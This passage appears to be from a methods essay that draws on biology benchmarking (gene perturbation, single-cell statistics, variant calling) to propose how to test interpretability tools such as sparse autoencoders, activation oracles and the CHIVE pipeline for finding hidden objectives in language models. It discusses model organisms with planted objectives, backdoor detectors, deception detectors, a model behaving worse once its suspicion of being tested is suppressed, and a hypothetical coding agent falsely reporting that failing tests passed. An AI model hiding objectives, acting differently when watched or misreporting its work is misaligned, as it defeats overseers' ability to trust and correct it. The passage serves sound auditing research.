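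The papers that introduced these networks had also compared them with baselines, but weaker ones. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model used to test scGPT, one of the foundation models, seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene. To reduce the risk of running a network badly, they asked the networks' developers to review the benchmark's code.

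*Systema*, a separate benchmark, also found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

### Were the metrics at fault?

A baseline can win because the competing tools are poor or because the metric can't reward a good tool. Mejia, Miller and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company Shift Bioscience, argued for the second explanation in *Diversity by Design* (2025) and identified two faults in the metrics.

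One common metric correlates the predicted and true changes relative to untreated cells. But perturbed cells may all differ from untreated cells in similar ways, whichever gene was targeted. Suppose this shared shift is (3, −2, 1) across three genes, and one perturbation produces (3, −1.5, 1). Predicting the shared shift gives a correlation above 0.99 but misses everything specific to that perturbation.

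The other fault affects the mean squared error, which counts every gene equally although most perturbations change only a few. The average over thousands of cells has little random noise, so it can predict the many unchanged genes well and get a good overall score even though it fails on the genes that do change.

To check for such faults, Mejia and colleagues added a positive control, a prediction known to be good. They split the cells that had received a given perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other. On one of their two datasets, this prediction had the worst mean squared error of all the predictions they compared, including the average of all perturbed cells. This is strong evidence against using mean squared error on such data.

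They then gave more weight to the genes that distinguish each perturbation from the others, and retrained a network called GEARS to minimize the weighted error. Its median score on pairs of genes rose from −0.068 to 0.555, where 1 is perfect and the average of all perturbations scores at most 0. The gain was smaller on unseen single genes, where GEARS overtook the average only for the 5% of perturbations with the most affected genes.

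These results show that a bad metric can make a network look worse than it is, and that training on such a metric can make it perform worse. They don't address the additive result, because Mejia and colleagues compared GEARS with averages, not with the sum of the single effects. A larger follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, covered 14 datasets and 13 metrics. On the metrics that passed its checks, deep networks beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, but they beat the additive baseline only "in some cases".

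*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 paper, suggests why both sides can find support. In about 40% of its evaluations, a simple baseline captured nearly all the predictable signal. In another 30%, simple baselines did badly, and deep networks were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Averaging over all perturbations hides this advantage.

Metrics can also create false discoveries. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, examined a standard procedure that makes one copy of a network's single prediction for each real cell, then tests whether the copies differ from untreated cells. The test treats the copies as independent observations, which multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 when there are 100 copies and 100 untreated cells. A statistic of 0.5, which is far from significant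 (*p* ≈ 0.6), becomes 3.8 (*p* ≈ 0.0001). In their data, 67.1% of 621 million predicted effects counted as significant.

Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets, using settings less affected by this error. The best was a random forest (a fairly simple machine-learning method) given a database of known gene functions. It beat both the linear model and the deep networks, which they ran with default settings.

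### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, by randomizing the network's weights to erase its training. They found that some popular methods produced similar maps before and after, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

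- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

To score an SAE, they sampled 100 of its latents and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. The language model then had to use the description to tell correctly from incorrectly highlighted tokens. The AUROC on this task is a common measure of how interpretable a latent is.

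On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Only the last version, with inconsistent tokens, scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. That pattern is easy to describe, but a network can produce it without having learned anything. The identity of the current token is a strong signal present almost everywhere, like cell division in the tumors.

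Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token *i*, the spread is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

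So the experiment counts more against the score than against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The result also doesn't hold for every model. Random networks scored relatively badly among the smaller Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

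### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents fire, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points.

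One test replaced the language model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The fully frozen versions did modestly worse than ordinary SAEs, while the soft-frozen version came close to them and sometimes did better. In another test, which used five latents to predict a label, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained SAEs.

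The last result is less damaging than it looks, because scores on such tests depend only on when latents fire, as Chanin's audit showed. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can do well on them. The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss, because preserving the model's predictions depends on the decoder's directions. If directions close to random can preserve those predictions, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

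### Explanations that contradict one another

A control is also useful when several tools explain the same prediction differently. Zhou and colleagues compared five explanation methods on neural networks trained on DNA. The highest rank correlation was 0.373, between a method that changes one letter at a time and one that fits a simple model to the network's responses. For another pair it was −0.021, meaning that the two methods' rankings of which letters mattered were almost unrelated.

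Agreement was better on the most important letters. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of methods by their top 20 letters, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair averaged 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that score share about 13 letters, although they describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

When methods disagree, at least some of them are wrong or are measuring different things, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Zhou and colleagues therefore masked letters in order of their supposed importance, which should make the network's confidence fall quickly if the explanation is correct. In the network they examined most closely, confidence hardly fell for two of the five proteins, whichever method they used to rank the letters.

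Those two proteins bind in regions with an unusual overall mix of DNA letters. The explanations may have been wrong, or the network may have relied on that mix, in which case no short list of letters would be correct. Comparing each method with random masking, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, would at least show whether its ranking was better than chance. They also recommend running the methods on sequences with shuffled letters.

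*Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) likewise advises using several methods. But agreement between methods isn't proof, since they can share a mistake.

### Four controls for interpretability tools

The controls differ in what they remove, so passing one is no substitute for the others.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
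| Randomize the model's weights | The result comes from the input text or the network's design, not from anything the model learned |
| Shuffle the labels | The tool can fit any labels, or information has leaked from the training examples to the test |
| Use an unmodified copy of the model | The tool would report the same thing about a model without the planted behavior |
| Randomize the tool's learned part | The result comes from the tool's size, its other parts or the investigator, not from what the tool learned |

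Comparing a tool's results on a trained model with its results on a randomly initialized one is a weak test for alignment purposes. Failing it is a serious problem, but a tool can pass by detecting grammar, which the trained model has learned and the random one has not.

**Shuffled labels** matter most for probes. An activation can have thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can often perfectly separate the statements labeled true from those labeled false, even if the labels are random. With random labels, its accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. A similar check applies to metrics. *AmbiModBench* (2026) notes that other benchmarks of gene perturbation hadn't tested which metrics detect a prediction assigned to the wrong gene.

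Randomizing the tool is straightforward for an SAE. For an activation oracle, researchers could ask the same question but supply activations from an unrelated text. This randomizes the tool's input instead of its weights, but it would similarly reveal answers that come from the question alone.

In the screening example, the investigator can measure the false-alarm rate by testing an unmodified copy of the model. The investigator shouldn't know which models are clean and should be free to report that a model has no hidden behavior. However, the unmodified copy hasn't had the model organism's extra training, so a tool that only detects traces of that training would pass this control. A better control is a copy trained in the same way on similar data that doesn't teach the behavior.

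Tools that subtract the original model's activations from the model organism's need a negative control that differs from the original model. If the control is an unmodified copy, the difference is exactly zero, so even an unreliable tool can't produce a false positive.

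## Checking findings with an independent kind of measurement

Controls and baselines can show that a tool's finding is wrong or unremarkable, but researchers need evidence from another source to show that it is right. Orthogonal validation means checking a finding with a different kind of measurement that does not share the tool's sources of error. DREAM5's organizers did this when they tested predicted gene links in living bacteria.

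Suppose a tool examines 1,000 possible findings, of which 100 are real. It reports 80 of the real ones and 90 of the false ones, so 47% of its reports are real. A second method then checks those 170 reports and confirms 80% of the real ones. How much its confirmation should raise our confidence in a finding depends on how many of the false ones it also confirms.

| Second method | Real findings confirmed | False findings confirmed | Share of confirmed findings that are real |
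|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors (confirms 10% of false reports) | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Shares some errors (confirms 40%) | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Shares most errors (confirms 80%) | 64 | 72 | 47% |

In the last row, agreement adds no evidence, because the second method is as likely to confirm the first tool's mistakes as its correct findings. This could be true even if the second method is accurate in general, since only its results on the first tool's mistakes matter here.

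Activation oracles and NLAs could share errors in this way, since both read activations and can recover the surrounding text from them. If both indicate that a model is thinking about fraud, they may both be repeating something in the prompt.

### Single cells checked against bulk samples

Biologists often want to know which genes change expression after an injury or a drug. Single-cell sequencing gives them thousands of measurements per animal, and there are many statistical methods for comparing the cells. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 of these methods. One member of the team later explained in *Hiding in plain sight* that they avoided simulations because a simulation's assumptions could determine which method performed best.

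Squair and colleagues found 18 published datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same purified cells both one at a time and in bulk. Bulk sequencing mixes the RNA of many cells and gives one reading per gene for each sample. For each kind of data, they ranked the genes by the strength of evidence for a change. They then counted how many genes the two lists shared among their top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top *k*, added up the counts, and divided the sum by the maximum possible total, *k*(*k* + 1)/2.

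The six methods that agreed best with the bulk data were all "pseudobulk" methods, which add up the measurements from each animal's cells before comparing the groups. The methods that did poorly treated every cell as a separate observation.

An example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose each group has three mice with 1,000 cells each. A gene's average expression varies between mice with a standard deviation of 1, and cells within a mouse vary around that mouse's average with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the group's average is then

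√(1²/3 + 3²/3000) ≈ 0.58.

Treating the 3,000 cells as independent gives an estimated uncertainty of about √((1² + 3²)/3000) ≈ 0.06. This is ten times too small, so ordinary differences between mice look like effects of the injury. Sequencing more cells shrinks this estimate further but hardly changes the true uncertainty. In Squair and colleagues' simulations, false discoveries got worse with more cells and decreased with more replicates.

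The bulk data were not a fully independent check. For 16 of the 18 datasets, Squair and colleagues analyzed the bulk samples with the same six statistical tests that the pseudobulk methods use, so the shared tests might explain why those methods agreed with the bulk results. Two further experiments count against this explanation. The pseudobulk methods' advantage disappeared when the team applied the six tests to individual cells, or to random groups of cells instead of all the cells from one animal. Both experiments kept the same tests and removed only the information about which animal each cell came from.

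The most independent check was also the smallest. Squair and colleagues sequenced cells from the spinal cords of injured and uninjured mice and analyzed them with a pseudobulk method and the Wilcoxon test, the most widely used single-cell method. They then took 19 genes that only one of the two methods had reported and measured their RNA directly in the tissue with a staining technique called RNAscope. RNAscope confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk method but only three of the 13 from the Wilcoxon test.

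Because this check covered only reported genes, it can't measure how many real changes each method missed. *Cell DiffErential Expression by Pooling (CellDEEP) highlights issues in differential gene expression* argues that pseudobulk methods miss more of them, and that earlier comparisons favored these methods partly because pseudobulk results were used as the gold standard.

Interpretability researchers can make the same statistical mistake by counting a thousand tokens from one conversation as a thousand independent tests of a probe, or 50 prompts given to one model organism as 50 model organisms.

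### A genome benchmark that didn't rely on the tools it tested

Variant callers are like the mutation callers tested with BAMSurgeon, but they compare one person's short DNA reads with a reference genome instead of comparing a tumor with normal tissue. To test a variant caller, researchers need a genome whose differences from the reference are already known.

The first widely used truth sets came from variant callers. According to *NCBench*, the Genome in a Bottle Consortium used the calls that three programs shared, and another set, Platinum, used the consensus of six. Consensus removes many errors, but it also removes parts of the genome where the programs disagree, which tend to be the difficult parts. *Genomic variant benchmark* notes that this biased the Platinum set toward easily accessible regions.

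In 2018 Heng Li and colleagues built a benchmark that did not rely on consensus. A human cell normally has two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and programs that assemble a genome can confuse them. The team used two unusual cell lines, CHM1 and CHM13, in which the two versions are almost identical, and assembled each line's genome separately from long reads. Together, the two genomes give the complete answer key for an artificial person who inherited one version from each line, hence the name "synthetic diploid". Variant callers are then tested on short reads of the two lines' combined DNA, made with a different sequencing technology from the long reads.

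Long reads are better at covering repetitive regions, where a short piece of DNA could belong in several places. *Accuracy and efficiency of germline variant calling pipelines for human genome data* points out that errors in an answer key built from long reads are less likely to match those of short-read tools.

The tools' false positive rates for single-letter variants were 5 to 10 times higher on the new benchmark than on the two older truth sets, according to *Crumble*, a paper on compressing sequence data. In the paper's own test, 65% of the false positives on chromosome 1 fell in regions that the synthetic diploid covered and the Genome in a Bottle set left out, so the older benchmark would have missed them.

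The synthetic diploid also has errors, because long reads contain their own errors, and it still excludes some regions. But the Genome in a Bottle truth sets later added long reads as well. According to an abstract posted by the Crop Science Centre (2022), the expanded version revealed eight times as many missed variants in one set of short-read results as the previous version.

The problem remains for anyone who applies a benchmark score to a new genome. Heng Li (2025) explains in *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data* that variant callers have error rates below 0.5% in regions where researchers trust the answer key, but closer to 5% across a whole genome. An interpretability benchmark that kept only the features that several tools agreed on would probably inflate scores in the same way.

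### Scoring gene networks by switching genes off

Biologists can also check a predicted link between two genes by intervening on one of them. If gene A regulates gene B, reducing A's activity should change B's expression. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used this test to score whole networks of predicted links. Its data came from two human cell lines in which biologists had reduced the activity of hundreds of genes, one at a time. After quality checks, 622 genes remained in one line and 383 in the other.

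For each predicted link from gene A to gene B, CausalBench compares B's expression in cells where A has been reduced with B's expression in untreated cells. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one set of values must move to match the other. If B's expression is 2, 3 and 4 in three untreated cells and 1, 2 and 3 in three cells with reduced A, the distance is 1. A network's score is the average distance over all its predicted links.

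A method could get a high average by predicting only a few very strong links. CausalBench therefore also takes random pairs that the predicted network doesn't connect, even indirectly, and tests whether reducing A changes B after all. The false omission rate is

FOR = false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives).

On simulated data, methods that use the results of interventions usually beat methods that use only untreated cells, but on CausalBench they did not. GIES, for example, did no better than GES, the same method without interventions. This may be partly because most of the methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to run them on smaller groups.

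CausalBench can't distinguish a direct link from an indirect one, because reducing gene A's activity also changes genes further down the chain. A less obvious weakness is that methods can train on cells that received the same treatment as the 20% held back for scoring. A method can therefore measure the effect of reducing A in the training cells and score well for reporting the same effect in the held-back cells.

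A simple method called MeanDifference may benefit from this. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PSGRN*, report that it slightly beat their own method on perturbation scores in one of two cell lines. But when checked against databases of known interactions, MeanDifference had clearly lower precision and recall than their method in both lines. When they held back all the cells for some of the perturbed genes, MeanDifference couldn't make predictions for those genes.

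Song and colleagues tested their own method, and their databases include many physical contacts between proteins, which are not the same as regulation. But their second way of dividing the data is the better test of whether a method can predict an experiment nobody has run. A measurement is an independent check only if the tool hasn't used data from the same experiment.

### Agreement between datasets

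If no second kind of measurement is available, researchers can at least repeat the analysis on new data of the same kind. In *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*, Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021) ran network inference methods on pairs of datasets from the same type of tissue. For two datasets of about 20,000 human retina cells each, GRNBoost2's top 100,000 links overlapped by 41%. Yet known DNA binding patterns supported only 1% of its links, and 4% appeared in a database of regulatory links for the retina.

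Both reference lists are incomplete, so the true precision is probably higher than 4%. Still, a method can reproduce false findings as reliably as true ones. For example, the expression of two genes that share a regulator will rise and fall together in every dataset.

Overlap also depends on how many links a method reports, and a method that linked every pair of genes would always be perfectly reproducible. In an earlier version of the study, Kang and colleagues did not limit the number of links, and GENIE3's two retina networks, with about a million links each, overlapped by 100%.

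Poor reproducibility is more informative than good reproducibility, because two very different networks for the same tissue can't both be complete and correct. But the data may cause poor reproducibility instead of the method. The overlap between GRNBoost2's networks fell to 3.4% for immune cells from colorectal tumors, where one of the two datasets had only 35 cells.

### CHIVE: explaining what unmodified models do

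Model organisms have known answers because someone planted the behavior in them. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test interpretability tools on behaviors that nobody had planted, so they used changes in a model's behavior as the independent measurement. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
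2. **Screen.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior and stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It typically runs 10 to 15 such experiments to find the cause.
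4. **Verify.** A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into test questions, each claiming that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are not obviously false, because the investigating agent had considered each one worth testing. After removing vague, unreliable or confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google.

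A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows the AUROC with each tool for three predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
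| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of questions and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but neither helped.

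Several members of the team had helped develop activation oracles and NLAs, so any bias toward their own tools would have pushed them toward a more favorable finding.

### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools' output. With the NLA, it changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

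In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and Gemma stopped choosing it when the investigating agent changed the default. The NLA's descriptions, however, were about giving examples of famous streamers. This explanation was plausible because xqc is a famous streamer, and it led the predictor to conclude that the default didn't matter.

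The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but it explicitly stated the causal link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

This helps explain why similar tools can succeed on model organisms. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. In CHIVE, the cause is one of many things in the prompt, so it doesn't look out of place.

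A model's own explanation may not be another independent source of evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its own behavior, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. Qwen predicted its own behavior no better than Llama did, and the result was the same when the roles were reversed. The researchers found no sign that either model used information about itself that an outsider lacked.

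### What CHIVE leaves open

CHIVE is a proxy, since anyone who can run the target model can run the edited prompt and see the result without a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on CHIVE is less trustworthy on questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The argument is reasonable, but the two tasks may need different abilities. An SAE could be poor at identifying which phrase caused an answer and still be good at detecting unstated suspicion.

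Karvonen and colleagues also gave the predictor read-only access. If it could edit prompts or activations, it could run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict, as MeanDifference can on CausalBench. The restriction keeps the test fair but excludes steering and activation patching, which may be the most useful methods for questions about causes. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

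CHIVE's behaviors are common by design, and a single clear edit can change them. A hidden objective might affect one answer in ten thousand and might not depend on any particular phrase. Karvonen and colleagues rightly don't treat the result as a judgment on every use of the tools.

### Ablation and steering as checks

To check a finding rather than predict an experiment's result, the natural next step is to intervene on the model's activations. Ablation removes something, such as an attention head or an SAE feature, to test whether the behavior needs it. Steering adds something to test whether it is enough to produce the behavior. Both measure what the model does, so they don't depend on how anyone interprets a feature's label.

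Ablation can miss a real cause if the model has a backup. Suppose two components each send a signal of 1 and the model acts on the larger signal. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing one component at a time would make both look unimportant. Only removing both reveals their role. Attention heads in real language models can have backups like this.

Ablation can also produce false positives. Setting an activation to zero may put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces, and that disruption may itself change the model's behavior. Swapping in the activation from another real input is usually safer, although combining activations from two inputs can still create an unnatural state.

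Steering a model with a strong "French" direction may make it write in French, but that doesn't explain why the model answered an earlier prompt in French. Steering can also create false evidence, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

Neither method shows that a feature's label is correct. Suppose an SAE feature labeled "deception" really represents fiction and role-play. Removing it might make a model more truthful in a test built around a fictional scenario, and the result would seem to confirm the label. Researchers need to test a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as a lie outside any story.

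A convincing intervention therefore starts with a specific prediction of what should change and what should stay the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyming experiment did this fairly well, because they could check for a particular new rhyme. Researchers should also try random directions of the same length, since any large enough push can change a model's behavior.

### Findings on production models

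Developers already use these tools on models they release, and describe some of the results in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic applies interpretability tools to questions without a known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and hedges most of the examples accordingly.

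The Sonnet 4.5 card, from September 2025, includes a check against behavior. Anthropic's researchers identified internal representations related to the model suspecting it was being tested, suppressed them by steering, and reran safety tests. Misaligned behavior became more common in some tests. This is better evidence than a label alone, because the researchers changed the representations and measured the effect on safety-relevant behavior.

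The model's worse behavior still has more than one explanation. The model may have behaved worse because it no longer suspected a test. But the same representations might also help it notice suspicious requests, in which case suppressing them would make it less careful even with real users. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to make the test scenarios more realistic without intervening on the activations, and see whether behavior changes in the same way.

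Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate why a model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. They traced the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Training data exist independently of the model's activations, so anyone with access to the data can check for such examples without trusting the NLA.

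It is less clear whether the NLA was necessary. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior and three others from the same study to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behavior, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The descriptions may have made this too easy, since the people who wrote them knew the answers. But the test is still a useful baseline because it separates the claim that an explanation is correct from the claim that the tool was needed to find it.

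### Labeling deception

All these checks need a measurable outcome. For a gene link, the outcome is a change in expression, and for a prompt edit, it is a change in how often a behavior occurs. Deception is harder to measure because a false statement is deceptive only if the model believes it is false and makes it in order to mislead.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when two failed. It may have misread the results, repeated a phrase that usually ends such reports, or tried to hide the failures. The words are the same in each case. A researcher training a deception detector who labels all three as deception may end up with a detector of false statements. Labeling each report by its guessed motive would mean training the detector on those guesses.

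This is the labeling problem that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised about deception detectors. They think several workarounds are valuable but not sufficient on their own.

Behavioral experiments can narrow down the explanations for the false reports. Researchers could ask the agent about the test results in a new conversation, where it has nothing to gain from a false answer. If it reads them correctly there, it is less likely that the agent simply couldn't understand them. Researchers could also vary the original prompt, for example by saying that someone will check the report or that failed tests carry no penalty. If the false reports disappear when there is no penalty, the agent's behavior depends on the incentive.

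Even then, the agent may have learned to write reassuring reports in situations that mention penalties, without representing anyone's beliefs. The experiments also assume that a model that reads the results correctly when asked directly in one conversation also did so while writing its report in another, which may not be true.

For now, researchers can make firmer claims about labels narrower than "lying". They can measure whether a report was false, whether the model could identify the error when asked, and whether the report changed with the incentive. A probe that predicts these results on new models and tasks would be useful for oversight even if no one can establish that the model was lying.

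## How to judge whether a tool would find a hidden objective

An evaluator deciding whether to rely on an interpretability tool needs several of these tests, because each can miss a fault that another would expose. Computational biologists have published advice on running such tests. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, give ten guidelines based on their experience. Mangul, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools*, draw seven principles from a review of 25 benchmarks published between 2011 and 2017.

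### Which of biology's rules carry over

Most of the advice on fair benchmarking applies unchanged to interpretability. Weber and colleagues tell evaluators to define a benchmark's purpose before starting and to tune every method with equal care. Mangul and colleagues cite a study of 14 programs that match RNA sequences to a genome, in which tuning raised the number of correct matches by 10% on average. Yet evaluators tuned the programs in only 44% of the benchmarks that Mangul and colleagues reviewed.

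Weber and colleagues also recommend testing a method on data with shuffled group labels, which contain no signal, and checking that its error threshold is accurate. If a program is set to allow 5% false findings, about 5% of its findings should be false. SAE feature labels and oracle answers come with no stated error rate, so the evaluator has to measure it.

Other rules need changing. Both guides are mainly meant to help biologists choose between methods, so a ranking is often enough. But the best of five tools might still miss most hidden objectives, so an evaluator needs to know the tool's error rates.

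Mangul and colleagues also argue that simulated data can only supplement a gold standard from real experiments. Biologists can sometimes get that standard by paying for a trusted method, such as Sanger sequencing, which in 2019 cost about 250 times as much per read as less accurate methods. No such method exists for hidden objectives, so tests of interpretability tools have to rely more on planted behaviors. This makes it more important to plant them in several ways.

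A tool's usefulness also depends on the investigator using it. In the CHIVE experiments, an NLA made one predictor much worse and hardly affected two others. Biology's rule about recording software versions should therefore also cover the investigating model, its instructions and its budget.

Finally, both guides recommend that evaluators publish all their data. Evaluators who use model organisms can publish their code immediately but should withhold the test models until they stop using them, so that AI investigators don't learn the answers in training.

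### Six steps

Evidence from both fields suggests the procedure below. Its pass criteria are proposals, and an evaluator should set the exact numbers before seeing any results.

| Step | Pass criterion | What a failure permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | An outsider can tell from the written claim which results would refute it | Nothing about the tool, but later results can't confirm the claim either |
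| 2. Run negative controls | False alarms on clean models stay below the stated rate, and the tool does worse when its learned part is randomized | An alarm is weak evidence, or the tool's learned part adds nothing |
| 3. Test on simulations whose assumptions differ from the tool's | The tool works when its assumptions hold and still meets a minimum score when each one is violated | If it fails even when they hold, the tool or its settings are faulty. Otherwise, the claim covers only models that meet the assumption |
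| 4. Test on behaviors planted in several ways and matched for strength | The detection rate meets the claim for every way of planting | The claim is false for that kind of training, if the behavior is present and the model intact |
| 5. Have outsiders run the tool blind, with equal budgets | Investigators find more with the tool than without it, by more than the margin of error | The tool doesn't help these investigators, though its output may still contain useful information |
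| 6. Check on unmodified models by another measurement | The tool improves predictions of a result that it had no access to | Success on planted behaviors doesn't carry over to natural behaviors of the kind tested |

### Stating a claim that can fail

The claim that an SAE "finds deception" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that an AI agent will report a hidden objective in at least 80% of chat models that have one and at most 10% of those that don't, given this SAE, $200 of computing and each model's weights, but no earlier version of the model. Access to earlier versions matters because Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing each model organism with its ancestor.

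Researchers often leave such conditions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They had picked the ten deliberately, but in a second check, two people examined 30 papers and found no such section either. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

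Vague claims also make results hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

Setting thresholds in advance prevents a developer from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, credits this practice with three of its most useful results. One was that late in training, estimates from attribution patching, a fast way to gauge how much each component matters, correlated negatively with the measured effects.

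The claim should also cover the whole method, not just one trained copy. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their explanations can be refuted, reproduced and used for prediction. None meets all three standards, and SAEs fail on reproducibility. These ratings are the paper's judgments, but Lan and colleagues likewise warn that SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features. An evaluator should therefore train several SAEs from different seeds.

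Some developers claim only that their tool suggests hypotheses for people to check. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that people most need help with generating hypotheses. They expect that a leading model could nearly always guess, within 10 to 100 attempts, roughly why an unexpected behavior occurs, so the harder task is picking the right guess. That may be true of a behavior someone has already noticed, but it is less reassuring for a hidden objective, which may produce no odd behavior to describe. They do see a use for such tools in scanning large numbers of transcripts, which an evaluator could test by counting the useful and false leads.

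### Clean models and clean results

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure false alarms. Its detector looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. It wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models (25%). These false alarms did limited damage because the automatic repair that followed reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But a false alarm about a hidden objective might delay a model's release for weeks, so the acceptable rate depends on what the developer does after an alarm.

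A test result that shows no faults also needs a control. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tests whether sequence models let later tokens affect earlier outputs. It accepts a clean result only if the same test, on the same loaded copy of the model, also finds faults that the researchers inserted. Without this rule, three models would have passed while in a broken state.

An evaluator could train a harmless quirk into a copy of the model under investigation and check that the tool finds it. This would expose a broken setup, but a tool that finds the quirk might still miss an objective that arose naturally.

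### Simulations and planted behaviors

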